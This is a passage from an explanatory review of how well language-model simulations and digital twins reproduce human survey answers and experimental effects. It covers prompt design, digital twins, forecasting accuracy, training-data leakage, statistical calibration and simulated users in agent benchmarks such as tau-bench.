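However, the group averages in the paper's appendix do not fit well with a smaller gap. The gap narrowed between party affiliations (from 0.021 to 0.017), but widened between income groups (0.123 to 0.157), marital statuses (0.028 to 0.052) and types of housing (0.046 to 0.097). The 10.6% may come from calculating the gap differently, such as within each study before averaging. Some of these groups are probably small, which makes their distances noisy. It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning improved predictions for everyone than that it made their accuracy more equal across groups.

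### Putting the theory in the instructions

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) use human data to choose the instructions that the model receives. They do not change the model's weights.

They worry that with enough attempts one can always find a prompt that reproduces a given set of answers. Suppose that people who may share $20 with a stranger offer between $6 and $9. A model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match them perfectly, but the instruction is useless if there is only $5 to share. A model told that it is self-interested but fair might match the same data and also give sensible answers in the $5 game. Testing the prompts on participants held back from the original game would not reveal this difference, because both would pass, so the researcher has to test them on a different game.

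Manning and Horton therefore write candidate prompts based on a theory, select the mixture of prompts that best fits one human dataset, and check it on related games before using it for predictions. Their main example is a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money. Players receive what they request, plus a bonus if they request exactly one unit less than the other player. A player who expects the other to request 20 should request 19, a player who expects 19 should request 18, and so on. The candidate prompts describe people who reason to different depths. Using fewer than 200 human responses, Manning and Horton found a mixture that closely matched the original players.

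Comparison prompts with no basis in theory, such as historical figures and Myers-Briggs personality types, sometimes fit one version of the game but failed on others. In four new games with different ranges of numbers, the theory-based mixture reduced prediction error by 53 to 73% relative to GPT-4o without extra instructions.

For the larger test, Manning and Horton made 883,320 games by combining different rules for choices, bonuses and payments. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. They had fixed the prompts months before creating the games. In the average game, the simulated players gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the prompts. The ratio was 1.38 against the Nash equilibrium and 1.48 against a leading psychological model of strategic reasoning.

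Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the result should hold on average for the population of games, but not for games outside it. It also applies only to people's first attempt at a game. Assistant models did comparatively well in one-off games in Shapira and colleagues' study too, so this may be a favourable setting for GPT-4o. Both economists declare a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations.

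No direct comparison between these prompts and Centaur or Socrates is available. The prompts need far less data and work with a model whose weights are not public, and their assumptions about people are written in plain English. However, they require a theory that applies to the new setting. Economists have one for a family of strategic games, but it would be hard to write a single theory for 210 experiments on everything from electric cars to partisan hostility. Training on the records is more practical for a collection that varied.

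## Digital twins of particular people

Socrates gives the same forecast for all 29-year-old women with the same demographic profile. Digital twins of these women have to differ, so their developer needs a record of what each woman has said or done.

### How to build a twin

The simplest method is to put this record in an assistant model's prompt, without changing the model's weights. Park and colleagues collected their records with an AI interviewer. It read out questions from an existing sociological interview script, such as a request for the participant's life story, and generated follow-up questions as the participant talked. To simulate someone, the researchers gave the model that person's transcript, an instruction to imitate them and up to four survey questions at a time.

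Other twins start from questionnaires. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. More than half of the questions are about personality, and the rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, prices and classic experiments on bias. One sample record describes a woman from the Midwest who strongly disagrees that she is talkative and would pay $5.98 for a large bottle of Purex detergent. The prompt contains her whole record, about 30,000 tokens long, followed by a new survey with the answers blanked out. It also includes instructions to fill them in as she would, allowing for human uncertainty and bias.

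### What the 85% means

The 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study made the first large claim for twins. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the interview-based twins reproduced people's General Social Survey answers at 85%, compared with about 70% for simulations that had only demographics. These are not the percentages of answers that the simulations got right. They are

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the twin matches}}{\text{share the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

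so if a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers and her twin matches 68 of them, the twin scores 85%.

In the current version of the study, which uses a newer model, the interview twins score 87% (69.4/79.5). The demographic simulations score 76%, barely above the 75% achieved by always choosing the most common answer.

Park and colleagues dropped the 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the interviews still contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Using such information to predict answers is legitimate, but it works only if the interview touches on the subject.

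### Nineteen studies with the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins much more broadly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Researchers from several fields designed 19 studies on topics they chose, such as hiring algorithms, fake news and luxury sweaters. They preregistered 164 outcomes, fixing what they would measure before they collected the data. In spring 2025, each of 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500 took part in at least one study. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, then answered the same questions in the same experimental condition.

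Accuracy in this study is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The table also gives the correlation between twins' and people's answers, which the researchers calculated across people for each outcome and then averaged:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
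|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Almost 90% of the twins' improvement in accuracy over random answers (0.105 of 0.119) comes from what the model had already learned about people in general. The demographic facts add 0.012. All the other answers add 0.002, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.37).

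The full record raises the correlation more, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Even the model with no personal information reaches 0.080, because participants often saw different versions of a question and the model responded to those differences.

Accuracy and correlation can differ greatly on a single outcome. In one study, participants rated how much they felt a lack of control. Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at ranking the participants, but their predictions were only slightly closer to the actual ratings.

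The choice of model doesn't seem to be the main problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, two Gemini models, Centaur and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500, and none was significantly better than the original GPT-4.1. The best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its sampling temperature set to zero.

The record itself may be a more important limit. For the larger studies, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model, XGBoost, on the full records of up to 650 participants and their answers to the question it had to predict. For the remaining participants, the correlation between its predictions and their actual answers stayed below 0.29. So either the 500 answers contain little information about these outcomes, or people's answers to the new questions are unstable.

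The correlation was higher for cognitive tasks and for questions about how people interact with technology, and lower for politics and for questions with a socially desirable answer. These comparisons were exploratory, but the lower correlation where one answer is socially desirable fits the evidence that post-training teaches assistants how people ought to behave.

### Why the two studies look so far apart

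Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues, who reported a much higher correlation, calculated it across questions for each participant. The table uses invented answers from four people and their twins to show how much the method of calculation matters. Each cell gives the person's agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, then the twin's.

| | "Friends matter to me" | "My taxes are too high" | "I would enjoy a night in jail" | Correlation across questions |
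|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7, 7 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 0.98 |
| Ben | 7, 6 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0.99 |
| Cara | 6, 7 | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 0.98 |
| Dan | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.99 |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Every twin puts the three statements in the right order, because nearly everyone prefers friends to jail. But on any one statement, the twins' answers don't help predict which people agree more than others. These twins would still have an accuracy of 0.92 on Peng and colleagues' measure. A company that wants to know which customers will buy a product needs the correlation across people.

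The current version of Park and colleagues' study probably contains the same effect. When the model was given only demographics, its predictions of people's Big Five personality traits had a correlation of 0.73 with their real scores, but its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale. Predicting the sample's average for everyone would have given the same error. This makes sense if the correlation was calculated across all five traits, because a model can raise that correlation by learning that most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic.

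The two kinds of correlation do not explain the whole difference between the studies. Both studies also compared their twins with a generic simulation that had no personal information. Park and colleagues' best twins, built from both interviews and surveys, agreed with the real person on 73% of answers and with the generic simulation on 64%. In the mega-study, however, the twins were closer to the generic simulation than to the real person, with average distances of 0.175 and 0.252 respectively.

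A likely reason is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. The General Social Survey mostly asks about settled attitudes and circumstances, while many of the mega-study's outcomes are reactions to something the person has just read. Park and colleagues' results from five economic games, which participants played for real money, support this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later, so more accurate predictions were possible, but using the interviews and surveys did not produce them.

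### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways twins misrepresent people. One, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too similar to each other. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, participants rated how grateful they felt after writing about a time when someone had helped them. People averaged 6.00 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 1.33, and the twins averaged 5.67 with a standard deviation of 0.71.

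When twins do differ, they often follow demographic stereotypes. The full twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins (an average distance of 0.132) than to those of the real people (0.252). That comparison is a little unfair, because the same model produced both sets of simulated answers, while real people do not always give the same answers twice. An earlier test of Twin-2K-500 implies that people's answers moved by about 0.18 of the scale on a retest.

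The study of luxury sweaters is a clearer example of stereotyping, though Peng and colleagues don't present it as one. Participants chose one of six sweaters, three for women and three for men. About 86% of the twins matched their person's choice of a men's or women's sweater. Agreement on the exact sweater was weak, with a kappa of 0.166, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If all the sweaters were about equally popular, twins that matched on men's or women's just as often but otherwise picked at random would score about 0.14. The twins' choices therefore seem to have reflected little of their people's taste beyond men's or women's clothing.

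Accuracy also differed between groups, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. It was higher for participants with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance. Park and colleagues found similar gaps in their sample. Accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the education groups that the model predicted best and worst when it used demographic prompts, and by 2.7 points when it used interviews and surveys. The consistency of participants' own answers differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so some of the accuracy gap may come from participants who answered less consistently rather than from the model.

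The twins' answers also showed leanings that their people did not share. They expressed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and less objection to hiring algorithms and online tracking. Peng and colleagues call these biases ideological, but the twins' answers also leaned on matters of taste. In one study, participants rated their preference between a minimalist bedroom and a colourful one, where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant definitely the minimalist one. People averaged 4.36 and their twins averaged 5.49. Partisan bias may be a smaller problem, at least in newer models, since Park and colleagues found that demographic simulations leaned liberal by only 0.03 standard deviations.

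The last distortion is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins know more and reason better than people do. One study tested the attraction effect: adding a third product that is clearly worse than one of the original two tends to make that one more popular. The 501 participants showed the effect (p = 0.01), but their twins did not. But even without the third product, the twins chose the product it was meant to favour much more often than people did, which left less room for an increase.

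Twins can make the opposite mistake with famous experiments. A classic study found that many more people agree to be organ donors if they have to opt out than if they have to opt in. Peng and colleagues repeated it word for word and found that the default had no significant effect on people but a large effect on their twins. When told they were already donors, 61% of people stayed on the register, compared with 88% of twins. In a similar scenario about green electricity, the default affected the people but not the twins. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the organ donation result from its training text. That is plausible, although the green electricity scenario also came from a published study, and Peng and colleagues had changed little more than the company names.

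Correcting for these distortions by judgement alone would be hard. Peng and colleagues asked 68 academics, managers and students to predict the results of five of the experiments, both for people and for their digital twins. The 95% confidence interval of the predictions contained the true effect in all five experiments for people, but in only two for twins.

### Personal details in Psych-201

In their study of post-training, Binz and colleagues put a short mock interview before each participant's transcript in Psych-201, with questions such as "What is your age?" and the participant's answers. Where available, they also included gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores.

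These details barely changed how well the models predicted individual responses, with effects ranging from *d* = −0.02 (slightly worse) to 0.02 (slightly better). The details did not help much even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

The result is good evidence that adding a few personal facts to a prompt is not enough to capture an individual. It is weaker evidence about twins built from long records, because the facts were much less detailed than a two-hour interview. The models could also see the participant's earlier responses, and once a model has seen a child's first fifty choices, knowing the child's age may barely improve its predictions.

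### The case for twins

Besides prompting, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' records and their answers to the target questions. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. With only demographics in place of the records, the same procedure reached 62.2%, so the gain depended on both the training and the detailed records. The method requires some people to have answered the target questions already, so it can fill in missing answers but cannot be used for a question nobody has answered.

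On entirely new questions in the mega-study, prompted twins' answers correlated with people's as strongly as those of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 participants' answers. A researcher who already has the twins could therefore get a rough ranking of people's reactions without running the study. The twins' accuracy, however, only matched that of an XGBoost model trained on about 75 people.

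Better data may help more than longer interviews. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Adding survey answers to the full interview raised accuracy by 3.4 points, partly because interviews were more useful for questions about work and background, and surveys for questions about attitudes. For the economic games, Park and colleagues suggest measuring how people divide money between themselves and others, or adding records of their actual behaviour, but they did not test either idea in their study.

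The same long records also made the simulated sample more realistic as a whole. The spread of answers was 70% of the human level with demographic prompts and 87% with the long records, which also made the correlations between attitudes less exaggerated. On eight measures of distortion, the combined records closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and people. Fine-tuning closed 69.3%, but neither method reduced hyper-rationality.

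In five experiments, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times the human effect with demographic prompts and still 4.9 times with the combined records. The sample an experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who used the combined-record twins to plan a study could recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

A twin of each person may be unnecessary for the many questions that are about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual training records. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples scored 80.9%. These results are for surveys from the same families as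 those in the system's training data. On new questions, the system's predicted distributions were further from the real ones than Claude's (a total variation distance of 0.0468 against 0.0331).

The mega-study's results for averages are less encouraging. The twins' average answer differed from people's by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues estimate that surveying about ten people would give an equally accurate average. With errors that large, researchers need at least some human answers to correct the simulated average.

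### Simile and the market for twins

Companies already sell simulations of people. Park and two of his co-authors, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, founded Simile, which raised $100 million in 2026. It has worked with the pharmacy chain CVS Health and the polling company Gallup. Peng and colleagues mention Simile alongside other start-ups in the field valued at around $1 billion.

Park and colleagues disclose these interests. They add that they designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before Simile existed, but made the revisions afterwards. The company cannot use the study's interviews because the participants consented only to academic research.

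Neither study tested Simile's product, so their results show only how well similar methods work. The evidence is most favourable for opinion surveys like Gallup's, which resemble the General Social Survey. It is much weaker for predicting what a particular pharmacy customer will do. A relative accuracy of 85% is not informative enough for that purpose. A buyer would also need the correlation across people and the score the same model gets from demographics alone.

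## When simulated answers support a conclusion about people

The accuracy a simulated sample needs depends on its use. For example, a campaign for the town's new tax could use simulated voters to find out whether its survey question is confusing, choose the best of several flyers, forecast how many percentage points a flyer will add to support for the tax, or estimate how many voters already support it.

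Mistakes in the pilot of the survey question do little harm, because the campaign will still put the question to real people. To choose a flyer, the campaign only needs to rank the flyers correctly, so a simulator that doubles every effect is good enough. For the forecast, the size of the effect must also be right, but an error in the level of support doesn't matter if it is the same with and without the flyer. That error would make an estimate of current support wrong.

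Even a pilot can mislead if the researcher draws too strong a conclusion from it. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes a study in which GPT-4 helped to write two personality questionnaires, one based on the standard psychiatric manual and one on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 forecast the average answer to each item before 600 people answered them. The forecasts correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for the psychiatric items and 0.85 for the astrological ones. But the astrological questionnaire was the worse instrument, because its items meant to measure the same trait were less consistent with one another. Forecasts like these could help a researcher find items that nearly everyone will agree with, but the researchers caution that they don't establish that a questionnaire measures differences between people.

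### Forecasting the results of experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of forecasting. It covered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond to the material in each condition, and the difference between the simulated averages was the predicted effect. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85.

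The real effects contain sampling error, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives correlations corrected for this error: 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.82 for GPT-3.5, and 0.25 and −0.09 for two versions of GPT-3. These can't be shares of the variation predicted, as the paper sometimes describes them, because one is negative. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to about 83% of the variation.

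Laypeople who forecast the same experiments reached 0.84, so evidently many of the effects were not hard to guess. Anthis and colleagues point out that Hewitt and colleagues did not report GPT-4's accuracy on the effects that people found difficult. Those are the effects scientists would most like forecast.

The same team's revised version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's forecasts were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, and prominent open models also did well. However, the predicted effects were systematically too large. taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch* puts the overestimate at about a factor of two and adds that human forecasters overestimate in the same way. A correlation cannot reveal this problem, because doubling every prediction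 leaves the correlation unchanged.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, the exaggeration was much greater than twofold and depended on what the model knew about each person. Researchers therefore can't correct every prediction by halving it. Any correction has to come from human results on similar experiments with the same simulator.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, by which they mean single studies that compare many interventions. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts. The megastudies are the more relevant test for someone choosing among designs. The 0.85 correlation pools effects from 70 experiments, so it could partly reflect an ability to tell experiments with large effects from those with small ones, which doesn't help anyone pick the best flyer within one experiment.

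### Simulated effects where people showed none

Later replications tested whether a simulated experiment leads to the same conclusion as the original. In the largest, discussed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou (2025) simulated 156 experiments from psychology and management. At best, 81% of the original main effects came out in the same direction and statistically significant. But when the original experiment found no significant effect, the simulation produced one in up to 83% of cases. The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was only about 0.5.

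Statistical significance in a simulated sample is evidently a poor way to screen ideas. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible flyers work. At these rates, the simulation would find significant effects for about 16 of the 20 that work and about 66 of the 80 that don't. Only about 20% of the flyers that passed would work, which is no better than choosing at random. Both rates are the highest among several models, so a single model may do better, and some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect.

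One cause is that simulations exaggerate effects. Another is that simulated answers usually vary less than people's do, which makes a small difference between conditions easier to detect than it would be among people. Adding more simulated participants makes this worse, because with enough of them any difference becomes statistically significant.

Accuracy also depends on the topic. Hullman and colleagues report that the replication rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a system that predicted 78% of the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which observe people in everyday settings, but did worse on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

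That 78% measures something different from the weak correlation Hewitt and colleagues found between GPT-4's predictions and the results of field experiments, since a forecast can pick the right outcome and still get its size wrong. A success rate also needs a baseline, because a forecaster who always said "it works" would do well if most of the treatments in a collection worked.

### Studies the model may have read

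Leakage, the presence of test studies in a model's training text, makes a simulator look more accurate than it will be on new studies. If 40 of 100 test studies were in the training text, and the model gets all of those and 60% of the others right, it scores 76%. Its chance of being right about a new study is only 60%.

Hewitt and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 was recalling published results by testing it on unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. The correlation for these studies was 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.85 for the whole archive. In the *Nature* version, it also remained high for studies that had not been published or publicly posted by the model's cutoff date. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just recalling results.

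But the check holds only for the model they tested. The training text of a model released in 2026 could well include these studies and the articles about GPT-4's success in predicting them. A researcher who uses such a model needs to check it against new experiments, and few do. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 papers that compared language models with human data and found only three that tested predictions on new data.

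In one of the other two papers, GPT-3, whose training data ended in October 2019, simulated American liberals and conservatives and reproduced their later disagreements over COVID-19 lockdowns, masks and vaccine mandates. In the other, models predicted poorly how much people would pay for products that did not exist, such as toothpaste in unusual flavours. Training on answers about ordinary flavours did not fix this. The results may differ because the pandemic divided Americans along lines already visible in older text, whereas little in that text indicates how much anyone would pay for a strange toothpaste.

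Leakage can also make a simulation wrong. This may have happened when Peng and colleagues' twins reproduced the famous organ donation result but the real participants did not. Josef Brüderl, a sociologist at LMU Munich quoted by taz, fears that such errors could accumulate. If researchers publish simulated findings, later models will learn from them and produce more findings of the same kind.

### Why a good record is not enough

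Hullman and colleagues argue that success on past studies, however great, doesn't justify treating simulated people as interchangeable with real ones in a new study. They object when a researcher finds that simulated and human answers agree well where both exist, and then relies on simulated answers alone where no human data exist.

They first argue that accuracy on the old studies is a fair estimate of accuracy on new ones only if the model was not trained on any of the old studies. Researchers can rarely rule out such leakage in the largest commercial models, because the developers don't usually release their training data. Researchers can instead choose a model with documented training data or use only studies newer than the model.

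The next premise is that even accurate predictions can give a wrong answer to the research question. What matters is whether the errors are related to the thing under study. The table gives support for the tax with and without a flyer, according to real voters and two imaginary simulators:

| Support for the tax (%) | No flyer | Flyer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 50 | 54 | 4 |
| Simulator A | 56 | 60 | 4 |
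| Simulator B | 52 | 60 | 8 |

Simulator B predicts the level of support more accurately than A, but it doubles the effect of the flyer. Simulator A is 6 points too high in both conditions, so its error cancels out. In general, if β₁ is a simulator's average error with the treatment and β₀ its average error without it, then

$$\text{simulated effect} = \text{true effect} + (\beta_1 - \beta_0)$$

The same thing happens in comparisons between groups. If a simulator overstates donations by one party's voters and understates donations by the other party's voters by the same small amount, its average error is zero, but the difference between the parties is wrong by twice that amount. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which predictions that were right 90% of the time biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40%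 of the time.

This premise is also a reason not to use realistic-looking answers as evidence about effects, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states. Simulator B would pass most tests of realism more easily than simulator A.

The last premise is that a researcher can't find out whether β₁ equals β₀ in a new study without human answers from both conditions. Collecting enough of these answers means running the experiment that the simulation was supposed to replace. Better prompts and further training may shrink the errors, but the researcher would still need the human answers to find out whether β₁ equals β₀.

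The argument is sound, but it shows only that simulated answers come without a guarantee, not that they are wrong. A forecaster with a good record on 70 experiments deserves some trust on the next one, as an experienced colleague does. Hullman and colleagues accept such judgements in exploratory work, where a researcher is looking for ideas. They reject them as confirmation of a hypothesis, because readers of a confirmatory study expect to know how often its method goes wrong.

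Manning and Horton could generalise to new games, at least on average, because they tested a random sample from a population of games they had defined. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the experiments social scientists will think of next, because nobody can draw a random sample of those.

### Correcting a simulation with 200 people

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. Suppose the campaign wants to estimate support for the tax. It takes the profiles of 5,200 randomly chosen voters, asks 200 of them for their opinion and simulates answers for all 5,200. Simulated support averages 0.62 among the 5,000 voters it did not ask. Among the 200 it asked, simulated support averages 0.60 and real support averages 0.54.

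The simulator is 0.06 too high for the voters whose real answers are known. Subtracting this error from the large simulated sample gives the corrected estimate:

$$0.62 + (0.54 - 0.60) = 0.56$$

One can also start from the human average of 0.54. According to the simulator, the 200 voters are slightly less favourable to the tax than the other 5,000 (0.60 against 0.62), so the luck of the draw may have made the human average 0.02 too low. The estimate of 0.56 accepts the whole of this adjustment. A method called prediction-powered inference decides how much of it to accept:

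$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n - \lambda\left(\bar f_n - \bar f_N\right)$$

Here *Ȳₙ* is the average answer of the *n* real people, *f̄ₙ* is the simulated average for the same people and *f̄_N* is the simulated average for the *N* others. The weight λ is 1 in the calculation above, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. The weight that gives the most precise estimate is

$$\lambda = \frac{N}{N+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

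With this weight, the variance of the estimate is the variance from the human sample alone, multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,r^2$$

where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. With a very large simulated sample, the factor is simply 1 − *r*². At *r* = 0.2 it is 0.96, so 200 people are worth as much as 200/0.96, or about 208. At *r* = 0.8 it is 0.36, and they are worth about 556.

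With 5,000 simulated voters the gains are slightly smaller. The table assumes that simulated answers vary as much as real ones:

| Correlation *r* | Best λ | Estimate | 200 people are worth | The same with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.544 | 208 | 122 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.550 | 263 | 192 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.555 | 520 | 455 |

The last column shows that the simple correction can be worse than having no simulator. At a correlation of 0.2, applying the whole adjustment adds so much noise that the campaign's estimate is only as precise as if it had asked 122 people and used no simulator. With the best weight, a simulator this weak adds only as much precision as asking eight more people. Peng and colleagues' twins had a correlation of about 0.2 with the people they simulated.

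The formula uses the correlation between individual answers within one study. Hewitt and colleagues' 0.85 describes how well GPT-4 predicted the effects of different experiments, so putting it into the formula would wrongly suggest that 200 people are worth about 720.

Gains have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, which made the human sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. Another study, which used 100 human answers to large social surveys, increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. If both studies had estimated simple averages, these gains would correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human answers. Better models should raise the correlation, but people's inconsistency from one day to the next limits how high it can go.

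Calibration is still valuable because it prevents a large simulated sample from creating false precision. Taken alone, the 5,000 simulated answers give an estimate of 62%, with a 95% margin of error of only 1.3 percentage points. This looks far more precise than the estimate from the 200 human answers, which is 54% with a margin of about 7 points, but the smaller margin ignores the simulator's bias. Calibration includes the uncertainty about that bias in the final margin, which would be about 4 points even at a correlation of 0.8.

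The method doesn't require an accurate simulator, but it does require that the 200 voters and the 5,000 come from the same population, or that the researcher can reweight them to match. If the 200 were volunteers from an online panel, the result would describe people who join online panels. It also requires that nobody trained or adjusted the simulator on the 200 answers, and that the samples are reasonably large. Hullman and colleagues add that no method can guarantee a correct estimate from one particular sample, and that a human sample large enough to measure the bias reliably may be large enough to answer the question by itself.

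The same idea works in experiments. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a model's predictions as covariates (extra variables the analysis adjusts for). The people in the trial still supply all the outcomes, and the estimated effect remains unbiased. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when different estimators of this kind improve precision, and provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and predictions. They consider replacing the participants altogether unreliable.

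### Five problems that may be solvable

Anthis and colleagues had made a more optimistic case the year before. They acknowledge that few social scientists use simulations and that results have been limited, but argue that the obstacles come down to five challenges, all of them tractable:

| Challenge | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity: answers are too uniform | In the game of requesting 11 to 20 units of money, models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's median choice was 17 | Give the model richer and more varied information about each person |
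| Bias: some groups come out wrong | A model trained to avoid stereotypes may simulate equal numbers of male and female chief executives, though about 90% of those at the largest US companies are men | Correct the biases that reduce accuracy, and keep those that real people have |
| Sycophancy: answers are too agreeable | GPT-4 was more trusting than people in a trust game, and became more so when told to trust | Ask for an expert's forecast instead of a role-play |
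| Alienness: the right answers arise in an inhuman way | Models matched broad personality patterns but not answers to single items | Develop better theories of how models work, and keep testing |
| Generalisation: accuracy drops in new settings | The unusual toothpaste flavours | The same |

Anthis and colleagues are optimistic mainly because most of the studies they reviewed used only a few of the available methods, typically a short prompt with demographic details. Much of the trouble also comes from training models as assistants, which further training could partly undo. Finally, models are improving quickly, as GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 on Hewitt and colleagues' experiments suggests. Anthis and colleagues therefore want researchers to build tests to repeat with every new model.

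This reasoning is most convincing for diversity, bias and sycophancy, where there are specific remedies to try. For alienness and generalisation, the proposal is to develop better theories, test more and wait for better models. Anthis and colleagues call these two challenges more fundamental and say that current methods may not fully address them. Yet a researcher has to rely on generalisation when no human data exist for the new study.

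Miller reported in 2025 that Anthis thought another year of work could improve simulations substantially. Results since then have been mixed. Socrates predicted unseen studies somewhat better after training on past experiments, but Peng and colleagues' twins were still too uniform. The *Nature* study still found exaggerated effects, although its main results came from an old model.

Anthis and colleagues and Hullman and colleagues disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Anthis and colleagues endorse using simulations now for pilot studies and for exploratory research, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm. Hullman and colleagues also consider these uses less risky, but warn that efficiency gains are not certain. A simulator may get the direction of an effect wrong when the real effect is small, as many are in social science. In simulated bargaining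 and auction experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside the human results, so that others can learn how far to trust such rankings. Anthis and colleagues encourage researchers to register simulated predictions before collecting the human data.

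Researchers disagree mainly about what simulations will be able to do in the future. Anthis and colleagues hope that simulations will eventually replace human participants in some complete studies, including ones that nobody could run with people, such as a trial of a large-scale government policy. Calibration can't help with studies like these because it needs human answers from the situation being studied. Anthis and colleagues instead propose testing parts of the simulation against people's responses. For a new tax system, a researcher might compare how simulated and real taxpayers respond to a higher rate or a simpler form. That would expose some errors, but it would not show whether the simulation is right about how millions of taxpayers react to one another once the whole system changes.

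## Whether simulated users measure AI agents correctly

AI developers also use simulated people to test AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, for example by changing an order in a shop's database. Testing a customer service agent requires customers, and hiring people to play them for every new version is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often have another language model play the customer. They also use simulated users in some safety tests.

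### How tau-bench works

Tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2024, is a widely used test of this kind. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each begins with an instruction that only the simulated customer can see. In one, the customer has just bought a 500 ml water bottle and wants to swap it for the 1,000 ml bottle they ordered recently. If that exact bottle is out of stock, they will accept a different material.

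The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the orders, follow the shop's written policies and make the change. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain whatever information the customer was supposed to receive. The agent passes a task only if both are true, and its score is the percentage of tasks it passes.

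This check does not measure how the simulated customer behaved. The agent may fail if the customer forgets to mention that another material is acceptable, and the task becomes easier if the customer volunteers this at the start.

In tau-bench, the simulated user only talks to the agent, and a program scores the agent. In other tests, a language model also rates the agent on the user's behalf, for instance on efficiency. A model may be good at simulating conversation but bad at simulating ratings, or the reverse, so each needs its own comparison with people.

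### Customers in four countries

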